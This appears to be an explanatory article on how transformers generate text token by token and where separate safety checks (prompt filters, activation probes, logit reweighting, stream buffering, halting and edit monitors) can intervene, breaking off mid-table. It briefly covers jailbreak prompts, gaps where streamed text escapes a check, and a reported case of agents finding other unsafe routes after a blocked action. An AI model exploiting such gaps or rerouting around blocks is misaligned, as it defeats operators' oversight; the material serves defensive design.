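# Token-by-token text generation in transformers and the points where a separate safety check can intervene

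## How a transformer writes an answer one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model handles as a number. Chat assistants, coding tools and translation services build whole answers by repeating this computation. Each time, a short routine picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 rounds.

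Nearly all of these networks are transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The encoder half of the network processed the source sentence, and the decoder half generated the translation token by token. Most later chat models keep only the decoder and treat question and answer as a single text that grows from left to right.

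The example in this section is the prompt "Shakespeare was a". *Tokenization and Basic Prompting*, a teaching notebook from Northeastern University, prints what happens to it inside Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model is too small to be typical, so the sizes below come from the larger Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in 2025 and whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Both models use the same tokeniser.

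### From text to numbers

The tokeniser, a separate program that runs before the network, cuts the prompt into pieces called tokens and looks up each one's number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. In the notebook, the 17 characters of "Shakespeare was a" become four tokens, "Sh", "akespeare", " was" and " a", with the numbers 2016, 36871, 572 and 264. The space before a word is part of that word's token, so the two words in "hello hello" get different numbers, 14990 and 23811.

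The cut between "Sh" and "akespeare" comes from byte-pair encoding and follows no rule of spelling or grammar. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted this 1994 compression method to language because translation models of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words badly. The method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a chosen number of merges. In the paper's toy example, the text contains only "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges produce an "r" at the end of a word, then "lo", then "low", then "er" at the end of a word. These merges can also split "lower", which is not in the text, into "low" and "er", which both are.

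Qwen's tokeniser starts from bytes, the 256 values in which computers store all text, so it can encode any string. Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts* gives 151,643 ordinary tokens. Each merge adds one token, so 151,387 of them come from merges and the other 256 are the bytes. In *Appendix B. Exercise solutions*, from a Manning textbook that uses Qwen3, the invented name "Ardwarklethyrx" becomes seven tokens, the last of them just "x", while the German words "Haus", "und" and "Garten" are one token each, presumably because the tokeniser's training text included plenty of German. Qwen's rule of thumb is three to four characters per token in English and about one and a half to two in Chinese. The textbook author Sebastian Raschka explains that developers usually fit the tokeniser first and keep it fixed while they train the network.

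The full vocabulary has 151,669 entries, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Of these, 26 are special tokens that mark structure, such as the end of a document, the start and end of a conversation turn, and the start and end of a call to an outside tool. The last token listed in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* is number 151668, which marks the end of the reasoning some models write out before they answer.

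A chat message reaches Qwen3-8B inside a template made of these markers. The template consists of an opening marker, the word "user", the message and a closing marker, followed by another opening marker and the word "assistant". The model continues from there. The network receives the conversation as one long sequence of numbers, in which only the markers and role names separate one speaker from the other. It is therefore important that ordinary text never turns into a marker, by accident or design. A guide to an earlier Qwen tokeniser on the documentation site Mintlify labels the default setting unsafe because the tokeniser produces a real marker when somebody types out its characters.

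### Through the layers

The network's first step is a table lookup. fast.ai's *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains this with a toy model that has 65 tokens and a table of 65 rows, where each token's number identifies its row. The table in Qwen3-8B has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers each, according to the model's published configuration file. That is 267 more rows than the vocabulary needs. In *several concerns about tokenizer and model embedding*, yinanxu asked about a similar gap in an earlier Qwen model. The Qwen team replied that the extra rows are unused and that it pads the table to a multiple of 128 because this makes the hardware compute faster.

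After the lookup, the prompt is four vectors, one per token, each 4,096 numbers long. These pass through 36 layers, which have the same structure but different weights. A layer's vector for one token position is called an activation, or hidden state, and one run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. *POP* (2026), a paper on faster inference, writes the arithmetic in two lines, with x for the activation that enters the layer:

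y = x + Attention(x, keys and values of earlier tokens)

x′ = y + FeedForward(y)

In Qwen3 both parts work from a rescaled copy of their input, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. Each part adds its output to the activation rather than replacing it, so the activation that leaves layer 36 is the token's original embedding (its row in the table) plus 72 additions.

Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another. From each position's activation the layer computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of " a", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position it may look at, divides by the square root of the key length, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. In the notation of Vaswani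 and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V and with d for the key length:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model uses softmax again to choose the next token, as described below. Dividing by √d keeps long vectors from producing huge scores, which would put almost all the weight on one position and, as Vaswani and colleagues suspected, slow down training.

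A decoder applies a causal mask so that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, and since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those positions get no weight. In the example, "Sh" can attend only to itself, "akespeare" to itself and "Sh", and " a" to all four tokens. The activations for "Sh" are therefore the same whatever text follows, and serving software relies heavily on this.

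Each layer of Qwen3-8B runs this procedure 32 times in parallel, once for each query head of size 128. The layer has only eight key heads and eight value heads, so four query heads share each key-value pair. The dot product itself carries no information about word order, so the 2017 design added a position signal to the embeddings. Qwen3 instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, as Manning's textbook explains.

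The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the position's 4,096 numbers into two sets of 12,288, passes one set through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two sets entry by entry, and projects the product back to 4,096 numbers. This block holds most of the model's weights. Calculated from the widths, each layer has about 42 million weights in attention and 151 million in the feed-forward block. Across 36 layers, that comes to 6.95 billion, the figure Qwen gives on its model card for everything outside the embeddings. The input table and the equally large output matrix add 1.24 billion, for a total of 8.2 billion.

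### From scores to one token

At the end of the stack the network needs only the activation at the last position, the one for " a". It multiplies this vector by the output matrix and gets 151,936 raw scores, or logits, one for every row. A softmax turns them into probabilities. With u for the logit of a candidate i and T for a setting called temperature:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At a given T, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the notebook's run, where T is 1, the first two entries of the vocabulary have logits of 8.71 and 12.75 and probabilities of about 0.0000007 and 0.00004. The second is about 57 times as likely as the first, because their logits differ by 4.04 and e^4.04 is about 57. The entry with the highest logit is number 2244, " great".

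As a smaller example with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary held just four candidates after "Shakespeare was a", with logits of 3, 2, 1.5 and −1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 4.5 and 0.4, which add up to about 32.3. Dividing each by that total gives the first column of probabilities. At temperature 0.7, dividing every logit by 0.7 before taking the exponential widens the gaps between the logits.

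| Candidate | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " great" | 3.0 | 62.1% | 73.5% | 80.7% |
| " writer" | 2.0 | 22.9% | 17.6% | 19.3% |
| " poet" | 1.5 | 13.9% | 8.6% | 0 |
| " banana" | −1.0 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0 |

At temperature 1, " great" is 55 times as likely as " banana"; at 0.7 it is about 300 times as likely. The last column adds top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose combined probability reaches a threshold p and discards the rest. Here p is 80 per cent. " Great" alone has 73.5 per cent, and adding " writer" brings the total to 91.1, so the set stops at two. Dividing both probabilities by 0.911 makes them add up to 1 again. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects " great" if it is below 0.807 and " writer" if it is above. In this example the draw is 0.90,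 so the answer begins with " writer".

Drawing the next token at random helps avoid the repetition that can result from greedy decoding, which always takes the top candidate. With greedy decoding, the notebook's small model continues with " great" and " writer", adds that Shakespeare was also a great actor, and then keeps repeating itself about how he used "his acting skills to enhance his writing". In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced such loops to a feedback effect: in the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition made the next more probable. They generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, a model of 762 million weights, and compared the probabilities it assigned to its own text and to human text. Methods that search for the most probable continuation produced text that was far more probable than human text, while plain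 sampling produced text that was less probable. In plain sampling, tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each have a tiny chance of being drawn, but the chance of drawing one of them is substantial, and a single bad draw makes the text after it go wrong.

Methods for cutting off that tail were developed over a few years around 2018. Top-k sampling, used for story generation in 2018, keeps a fixed number of candidates, such as the 40 most likely. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no fixed number works everywhere. After some prefixes, hundreds of words are reasonable and a small k makes the text bland, while after others only one or two make sense and a large k lets in nonsense. Their top-p rule, released in 2019 and published in its final conference version in 2020, varies the number of candidates with the shape of the distribution, in practice from one to about a thousand. Temperature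 is much older and dates from work on neural networks in the 1980s.

These settings are still standard. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 for ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B, and 0.6, 0.95 and 20 for answers with written-out reasoning. It also warns, in capital letters, against greedy decoding. The exact values seem partly a matter of taste. PhilippeEiffel, a user of the newer Qwen3.6, pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that its model card listed a recommended top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20 in one place and 1.0 and 40 in another, for the same mode.

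### What the order of the steps implies

One step gives the probability of one token. For a whole answer the probabilities multiply. With x for the prompt and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the answer, *PrefillShare* (2026), like most papers in the field, writes:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t from 1 to T

This factorization is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any way of producing text, but a transformer actually computes the factors in this order. The prefix is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the network cannot compute the distribution for token t until the prefix contains token t−1.

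Each choice is therefore final before the next computation starts. Once the draw has produced " writer", every later distribution depends on "Shakespeare was a writer", and the loop never goes back to try " great". A model can correct itself by writing more tokens, but the mistaken ones stay in the text.

Choosing the likeliest token at each step also does not guarantee the likeliest answer overall. Suppose, using the table's probabilities at temperature 1, that the likeliest word after " great" has a probability of 20 per cent and the likeliest word after " writer" has 90 per cent. The greedy path, through " great", then has a joint probability of 12 per cent, while the path through " writer" has 21 per cent. Nobody compares every possible answer to find the likeliest, because with this vocabulary there are more than 10⁵¹ answers of ten tokens.

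The complete answer does not exist in readable form until the model generates the last token. Forty tokens into a 400-token reply, the model has produced only those forty tokens and a set of probabilities for the next one. Its activations may well contain hints of where the sentence is heading, but the remaining 360 tokens depend on random draws that have not yet happened, so a second run from the same point could end quite differently.

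### Prefill, decode steps and the KV cache

To get its second word, the notebook adds " great" to the prompt and runs all five tokens through the network from the start. Most of this computation is repeated, because the causal mask ensures that the first four tokens produce the same keys and values as before, apart from rounding. Serving software therefore stores those keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, and runs only the new token through the network.

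This divides the work into two phases. In the first forward pass, called prefill, the network processes all prompt tokens in parallel, stores their keys and values, and produces the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Each later pass, called a decode step, takes only the token just chosen as input. In every layer, the network computes that token's query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and uses the query to attend to everything stored there. The step ends with new logits. In the example, prefill fills the cache for four positions, and " writer" is drawn from the resulting probabilities. The next step processes " writer" alone, and the cache grows to five positions.

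When the software picks a token, the network has computed the probabilities that led to it but has not yet processed the token itself, so the token has no activations or cache entry. The network computes these one step later, and usually never computes them for the final token of an answer.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 256, recomputing everything would send 288,640 token positions through the network, compared with 1,255 with a cache.

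The price is memory. For Qwen3-8B the cache needs a key and a value (2) in each of 36 layers, for 8 heads of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number:

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token

The two letters "Sh" take up 144 kibibytes for as long as the conversation lasts. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 147 megabytes, and a context of 32,768 tokens, the longest the model handles without special adjustment, takes 4.5 gibibytes. These figures would be four times as high if each of the 32 query heads had its own key and value head, which is why the query heads share them. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) studied the extreme version, in which all query heads share one pair. Even with sharing, larger models need more memory. In *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, Li, Wang and Chen (2026) use the same formula to calculate that a typical model with 70 billion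 weights and 80 layers needs about 320 kibibytes per token, or 40 gibibytes for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

The two phases also run at very different speeds. Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeKV*, timed Llama-3.1-8B, a model by Meta of about the same size as Qwen3-8B, on a single A40 graphics card. Prefilling a prompt of about 1,000 tokens took 0.19 seconds. Writing 256 tokens took 8.6 seconds, or 34 milliseconds each. An output token cost roughly 180 times as much time as a prompt token, although the network does about the same amount of arithmetic for both. They break the waiting time down like this:

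total time = time to first token + number of output tokens × time between tokens

The difference comes from memory traffic. *Block Transformer* (2024) explains that a decode step can process only one token, since each needs the previous one as input, but must load all the model's weights and the whole cache. Prefill loads the weights once for the entire prompt. The Qwen3-8B files on Qwen's download page total 16.4 gigabytes, and a decode step loads about 15 of those, skipping most of the input table. Li and colleagues put the memory bandwidth of data-centre graphics chips at 1 to 5 terabytes per second. Even with no other delay, a token therefore takes between 3 and 15 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. Operators reduce the problem by batching, where one pass over the weights serves many users, or by speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several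 tokens and the large one verifies them in a single pass. With either method, each token still depends on those before it.

Some systems now run prefill and decode on different machines and send the cache from one to the other. Behnam and colleagues also used a different model for each phase. Llama-3.1-8B processed the prompt, and a small trained module translated its cache into the format of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which generated the answer. A request took 2.96 seconds, a third of the time the larger model needed alone, and the best of their model pairs recovered up to 80 per cent of the difference in quality between the smaller and larger model. Evidently a cache holds a good part of what a model has computed about a prompt. It is also specific to the model that produced it, which is why it had to be translated.

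### Back to text, and the end of the answer

The loop produces numbers, and the tokeniser turns them back into text by looking up the bytes for each number and joining them. This is simple in English, but in other scripts a single character can take three or four bytes, and a token may end in the middle of one. A program that shows the answer while the model is still writing must then either wait for the next token before displaying the character or print a replacement character. The tokeniser can also drop special tokens at this step so that the reader never sees them.

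The network can always produce probabilities for another token, so something has to end the loop, usually a stop token. This token marks the end of every turn in the training data, so the model learns to give it a high probability where an answer is complete. When the software draws the stop token, it stops generating. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) notes that whoever runs the system can't know the position of the stop token in advance, so a request for one sentence and a request for an essay can look alike at the start.

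The stop token is an ordinary entry in the vocabulary, and the surrounding software applies the rule that it ends the answer. Qwen's documented default settings for Qwen3 list two stop tokens, 151645 for the end of a turn and 151643 for the end of a document. According to the documentation of Forgather, a software project, the widely used Transformers library takes the rule from a small settings file stored next to the weights. For Llama 3, that file lists three stop tokens. *Qwen3.5-9B (+ generation_config.json)*, on Hugging Face, is a user's repaired copy of a newer Qwen model that came without the file. Serving programs recognised only the original model's end-of-document marker, so they kept generating text after the model produced its end-of-turn marker.

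Developers can also end an answer with a stop string, a sequence of characters that makes the software stop when it appears in the text. The software has to check the decoded text because the same characters can be split into tokens in more than one way. In a typical example, Northeastern University's notebook gives a base model, which has had no training in conversation, the opening of a Python function that computes factorials. The model completes the function correctly, then adds an unwanted main program before it produces the end-of-document marker. The notebook cuts the result at the first blank line and describes this as "definitely a hack", but also what people do in practice. Because the cut comes after generation, the model has already spent time on the extra text. Serving software can avoid this by checking for the stop string after every token and stopping as soon as it appears.

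The third way generation can stop is by reaching a length limit, regardless of content. The notebook allows 50 new tokens, and the greedy text about Shakespeare's acting skills ends there without a full stop. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most uses of Qwen3-8B. The model's configuration sets a default maximum of 40,960 positions, which leaves 8,192 for the prompt.

Every stage of this process produces data, even if it lasts only a few milliseconds. The data includes the prompt as text and as token numbers, an activation of 8,192 bytes for each token in each of the 36 layers, the growing cache, 151,936 logits per step, the number of the chosen token, the text decoded so far and the finished answer. Software normally discards most of it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists an option, off by default, that makes the library also return the activations, which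 it calls hidden states. A safety check or other program with access to the right stage could read any of this data.

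## Where a check can attach and what it can do there

A check can have a very simple interface. It takes in the prompt, the answer or the model's internal features and returns "allow" or "block". *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way in a survey of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. On "block", the software sends a stock reply such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". To succeed, an attacker must get the check to return "allow" and the model to write the harmful answer.

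Wang and colleagues sort checks into those that run before, during and after generation. Checks that run during generation can use several different kinds of data, but not everyone has access to all of them. The host, meaning whoever runs the model, has access to everything. Someone who downloads Qwen3-8B and runs it on their own machine is also a host. An API customer sends requests to a host over the network and gets text back.

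| Attachment point | What a check can read there | What it can do | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text before tokenisation | The new message and earlier turns | Observe, delay, stop, replace | Customer or host |
| Activations during prefill | One vector per layer for every prompt token | Observe, delay, stop, replace (the activations) | Host |
| Activations at each decode step | One vector per layer for the newest processed token | Observe, delay, stop, replace (the activations) | Host |
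| Logits before sampling | A score for every possible next token | Observe, delay, stop, reweight | Host; a customer only if the API offers it |
| Sampled token | The chosen token and the prefix | Observe, delay, stop, replace (by drawing again) | Host |
| Buffered chunk | A stretch of decoded text and everything before it | Observe, delay, stop, replace | Host, or a customer that buffers the stream |
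| Finished answer | The whole text | Observe, delay, stop, replace | Customer or host |
| Tool call before it runs | The tool's name, its inputs and the history | Observe, delay, stop, replace | Whoever runs the tool |

Stopping a request at the prompt takes the least computation, because the model never has to run. A check there also has the least information, since it can't see the answer, and an odd-looking question may get a harmless one. Some early checks measured how improbable a prompt's wording was. According to Wang and colleagues, this works only against attacks that add unreadable strings of characters.

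*PGuard* (2026), a system from an Alibaba team, reads activations from selected layers during prefill and can classify the prompt before the answer begins. It then produces a score at each decode step.

PGuard produces each of those later scores one step after the model selects the token, because the token's activations don't exist until the pass that computes the logits for the next token. If the software sends tokens immediately, the reader gets each one before PGuard has scored it. The operator can avoid this by holding every token back for one decode step, which would be about 34 milliseconds at the speed Behnam and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B. This delay doesn't accumulate, because the whole stream runs one step behind. If an answer hits its length limit, a check on activations misses the last token unless the software runs one extra pass.

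The logits are the only place where a check can see the tokens the model could have chosen but didn't. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, a documentation page for its Dynamo serving software, describes the usual interface, in which a small program receives the token numbers so far and the logits at every decode step, and changes the logits in place. vLLM, an open-source serving engine, has a similar interface. After the draw, a check can still discard the token and draw again from the same logits, which takes almost no extra compute. But the token may be only a fragment of a word, so the check has little to judge.

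A text-based check has more text to examine when the software buffers output in chunks. In Amazon Bedrock's default mode, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), the software holds one or more chunks until it has scanned them, which delays the text. An asynchronous mode avoids the delay but releases chunks without waiting for the scan. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, a paper on exact pattern matching in streams, Frost (2026) stresses that the decision must come before the release of the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern. A check on the finished answer has the full context, but if the answer was streamed, the reader has already seen it.

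Where a safety check runs doesn't determine what it reads. *Trust The Typical* (2026) embeds its check in vLLM, where it could have had access to the model's internals, but the check reads only text.

Customers see little of what the host's checks do. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the response a customer receives when a host-run classifier intervenes. The response contains the label "refusal" and usually a policy category such as "cyber", but no score. The classifier can stop a request before any output or partway through. If it stops partway, some text has already been sent, and Anthropic tells customers to discard it. A customer's application usually sits between the host and the reader, so there are two release boundaries, one between the host and the application and one between the application and the reader. An application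 that buffers the stream can therefore still keep the partial text off the screen. Customers can also arrange for a second Claude model to take over and continue the partial text on the same stream.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these interventions from two events that may look similar to a user. One is an error code for a request that fails input validation. The other is a refusal the model writes as ordinary text, which involves no separate check.

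### Degrees of interference

Every method in the table leaves the weights unchanged, so its developers can fairly say that it does not change the model. They can mean four different things by this.

The mildest checks only read from the model. PGuard, for example, copies activations out of the forward pass and attaches its risk scores to the response as extra data, without changing the logits or the sampling. The application determines how to use the scores. Stronger checks act on text outside the model by blocking a prompt, withholding a chunk or replacing an answer. A check interferes more deeply if it alters the choice of token, and more deeply still if it alters the activations from which the model computes its logits.

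Reading, and acting on text only after a flag, leave the output distribution intact until that flag. With p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with y, and F for the set of answers the check flags, the reader receives:

an unflagged answer y with probability p(y | x)

the stock reply with probability Σ p(y | x), summed over all y in F

Each harmless answer is exactly as likely as it was without the check. Reweighting has a different effect. If a check adds an amount bᵢ to the logit of each candidate i, then at temperature 1 the new probabilities are:

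q(i) = p(i) exp(bᵢ) / Σⱼ p(j) exp(bⱼ)

When a check changes the score of one plausible token, it changes the softmax denominator and therefore the probability of every other token. Suppose a rule forbids " writer" in the four-word example after "Shakespeare was a", at temperature 1. If the check halts generation only after " writer" is drawn, " great" stays at 62.1 per cent and the 22.9 per cent of runs that draw " writer" end in a refusal. If the check instead sets the logit of " writer" to minus infinity before the draw, there are no refusals, and " great" rises to about 81 per cent, " poet" to 18 and " banana" to just over 1. The first word then becomes part of the prefix, so the difference affects the rest of the answer.

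The effects of changing activations are harder to calculate. If a program adds a vector to the activation at layer 20, layers 21 to 36 all compute from the changed version, and the keys and values they store in the cache affect later tokens. An operator can limit either kind of change by switching it on only after a flag. PGuard allows this by including steering among the responses an application can choose.

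Wang and colleagues describe defences that modify or perturb the prompt to break an attack hidden in it. Such a program works entirely outside the model, but it changes the model's output distribution even if nobody has flagged anything, because the model receives a different prompt.

An operator who has measured how well a model writes code can keep that result after adding a check that only reads or blocks, and needs to measure only the false alarms and the delay. If the check changes the logits or activations, the operator has to measure the model's coding again. Retraining the weights to make a model refuse also requires new tests, because it can affect every answer, and the operator can't switch it off for a single request.

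### Rules that a halting check can enforce

A check cannot enforce some rules, however accurate it is. The theory behind this comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), in which Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the security parts of operating systems work like this. The monitor has access to the program's history and the step it is about to take, but not to later steps or to what the program might have done in another run.

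For a language model the steps are tokens and a run is an answer. Let P(σ) mean that the answer σ obeys the rule. Schneider showed that a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each answer on its own, without comparing it with other possible answers.
2. If an unfinished answer τ breaks the rule, no continuation repairs it: ¬P(τ) implies ¬P(τσ) for every σ.
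3. If an answer breaks the rule, it does so after some finite number of tokens: ¬P(σ) implies ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i tokens.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties, a technical term that has nothing to do with harm. It covers "never use the letter e" but may well not cover "always be kind."

The rule "Never print the string 'swordfish'" meets all three conditions. In any answer that contains the word, one particular token completes it, and nothing the model writes afterwards can remove it. A check can hold each token, inspect the decoded text, and stop the output before releasing the token that completes the word. The reader may still see "swordf", which satisfies the rule as written but perhaps not its author's intent.

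The rule "The answer must end with a warning" fails the second condition. After "Take two tablets", the answer breaks the rule, but the next sentence could still be the warning, so no token makes the violation final while the model can keep writing. Halting doesn't help, because then the warning never comes. In a similar example from Schneider, once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

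The first condition rules out some requirements that people have for chatbots. For example, a monitor cannot tell from a single answer whether it depends on the customer's nationality, because that requires knowing what the model would have written for someone else. This is a version of what Schneider calls information flow. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never mentioning nationality, but it will then also block acceptable answers. Under the theory, a rule that blocks all output enforces every safety property.

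Even some safety properties are unenforceable, because a monitor must be able to stop what it is watching. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. When the time is nearly up, a monitor can terminate the program but can't stop the clock. The rule is enforceable if the limit is counted in execution steps instead of seconds. So a check can guarantee that an answer has at most 500 tokens, but it can't guarantee that a useful answer arrives within two seconds. A check that runs after the release boundary can only report what it finds, because it can no longer stop the release.

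### Holding text back and adding to it

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave the monitor more options. Their truncation automaton is essentially Schneider's monitor and can only halt the run. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add some, and an edit automaton can do both. They required each monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that discards whatever the model writes and always prints the same approved paragraph is sound.

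The extra powers matter less if the monitor has to work in lockstep, passing on each action of a valid run before it looks at the next. A service does roughly this when it streams every token on arrival. Ligatti and colleagues proved that in lockstep all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly the safety properties, provided the program can take any action in any order and end at any point. If an unfinished run breaks the rule, the monitor has to change something, because the run might end there. But if a later action would have made the run valid, the monitor has changed a run that it should have passed on intact.

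A monitor can enforce more rules if it can wait. An edit automaton can hold back every action until the run so far obeys the rule, then release what it has held. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this enforces any property of finite runs that a computer can decide, not just safety properties. Under the warning rule, the check holds the answer until the text so far ends with a warning. For most answers that means waiting for the last sentence, so the answer can't be streamed, and if no warning appears, the reader never receives it.

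A real service can do better than this, because the generating software detects the end of an answer before the reader does. A check can therefore stream the answer as usual and append the warning if it is missing when generation ends. This is consistent with the lockstep result, which assumed that a run might end anywhere without notice. Ligatti and colleagues also studied systems in which only certain runs are possible, and in those systems insertion does let a monitor enforce more than safety properties in lockstep.

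A check can insert only what it can produce. *Edit Automata* mentions secret keys and passwords as data that a monitor may be unable to supply. A check can easily append a standard warning, but to enforce a rule that a medical answer must end with the correct dose, it would need to know that dose.

The 2003 proofs covered only runs that end. Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* extended the theory to programs that may run forever. It again showed that edit automata can enforce all reasonable safety properties and some rules that are not safety properties. A chat answer always ends, if only at the length limit, so the extension matters more for software agents that keep working indefinitely.

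Delaying output is harder when an agent acts through tools. A check can hold text back for two seconds without changing it, but an agent usually needs the result of a tool call before it can continue. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation appears, but a gate in front of a real payment system has to decide immediately. If it allows the payment, it can't take it back, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it can substitute one action for another.

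*Soteria* (2026) reports a benchmark in which an agent must read a file back after writing to it. An existing rule checker, NeMo, can block a write that has no earlier read, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria examines a plan before the agent carries it out and requires the later read on every path that counts as success. Because it has information about future steps, it falls outside the class of monitors Schneider analysed. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), blocking single actions does not guarantee a safe result, because models have found other unsafe routes after a direct violation failed.

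### When the check can be wrong

The enforcement proofs assume that the monitor can tell whether an answer breaks the rule. This is true for a rule about a fixed string but not for a rule against harmful answers, where a real check will both miss violations and block acceptable text.

Ray treats this as a statistical problem. If a check may miss at most a share β of violations, the information available to it determines the lowest rate of false blocks it can achieve, roc(β). Combining classifiers that use the same information can't get below this limit. More information either lowers the limit or leaves it unchanged. The theorem covers a single decision whose circumstances the check doesn't influence. It doesn't cover an agent that tries something else after a block, and Ray shows that scores collected without the check in place may not predict how well it will work once it is in place.

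Within those limits, the result is a good reason to wait for the full answer before checking it. The full answer includes its own first half, so the best possible check on the whole text is at least as accurate as the best possible check on half of it. A particular classifier may fall short of the best possible one.

Reading activations saves a check from repeating computation the model has already done. *PGuard* argues for reading them because a separate guard model has to process the same text again to reach an understanding that the protected model already has. Activations contain no additional information in Ray's sense, since the weights and the tokens so far determine them completely, apart from rounding. A check with the weights and unlimited computing power could work them out from the text.

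## Changing the scores of the next token, from 2019

The crudest way to keep a word out of an answer is to lower its logit before the next token is sampled. OpenAI's API has a setting for this called logit bias, which adds a number from −100 to 100 to the logit of any token the customer lists. One of OpenAI's examples uses a bias of 5 to encourage the word " microwave". At temperature 1, this multiplies the token's probability relative to every other token by e^5, or about 148. A bias of −100 multiplies it by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which effectively bans the token.

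However, the setting bans tokens rather than the words people want to ban. Vellum's *What is Logit Bias and how to use it* gives the example of a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from writing "stupid". The word is two tokens, 267 and 16263, but with a space in front it is a single token, 18754. The example bans all three. That still leaves "Stupid" with a capital letter and other ways of splitting the word into tokens. Six letters can be divided in 32 ways, and OpenAI warns that a banned word can reappear as a sequence of other tokens. The ban also makes those unusual sequences more likely, because the softmax spreads the banned token's probability over the rest.

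The same ban affects harmless words. Byte-pair encoding usually numbers tokens in the order of their merges, so a number as low as 267 belongs to one of the first and most common merges, presumably "st". Banning that token makes it harder for the model to write any other word that is normally split into tokens that include it.

A word list also ignores context. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". If the next word is "her", the sentence will probably describe an assault, while "his" could lead to something harmless, such as "his coat". Nobody would ban "her" outright, so to handle such cases the software has to recalculate the bias at every step from the text so far.

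### Guided decoding, 2019 to 2021

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used a small classifier to steer GPT-2 as it generated text. Their method, PPLM, changes the logits indirectly by altering the KV cache. At each step the classifier, a single layer with about a thousand weights per attribute, estimates how likely the text is to have the desired property. PPLM computes which changes to the cached keys and values would raise that estimate, shifts the cache slightly in that direction, and repeats this three to ten times. It then runs the model again on the altered cache to get new logits. On their own, these shifts soon produce nonsense that satisfies the classifier, so PPLM also penalises distance from the model's original distribution and samples from a blend of the old and new probabilities.

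To test PPLM on toxic language, Dathathri and colleagues used prompts that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output. PPLM cut the share of toxic samples from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. On three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell for two, from 10 to 6 per cent and from 12 to 4, but rose from 8 to 10 for the third.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, worked only with the logits. Their rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let h be the prefix, v a candidate for the next token, and S the event that the finished answer is safe. There are two ways to write the probability that the model picks v and the answer ends up safe:

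p(v | h) · P(S | h, v) = P(S | h) · p(v | h, S)

The last factor is the distribution a safe answer would follow. Dividing both sides by P(S | h), which is the same for every candidate, gives:

p(v | h, S) ∝ p(v | h) · P(S | h, v)

So the software multiplies each token's probability by the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end safely, then rescales the products to add up to 1. With three invented candidates:

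| Candidate | Model's probability | Estimated chance of a safe ending | Product | New probability |
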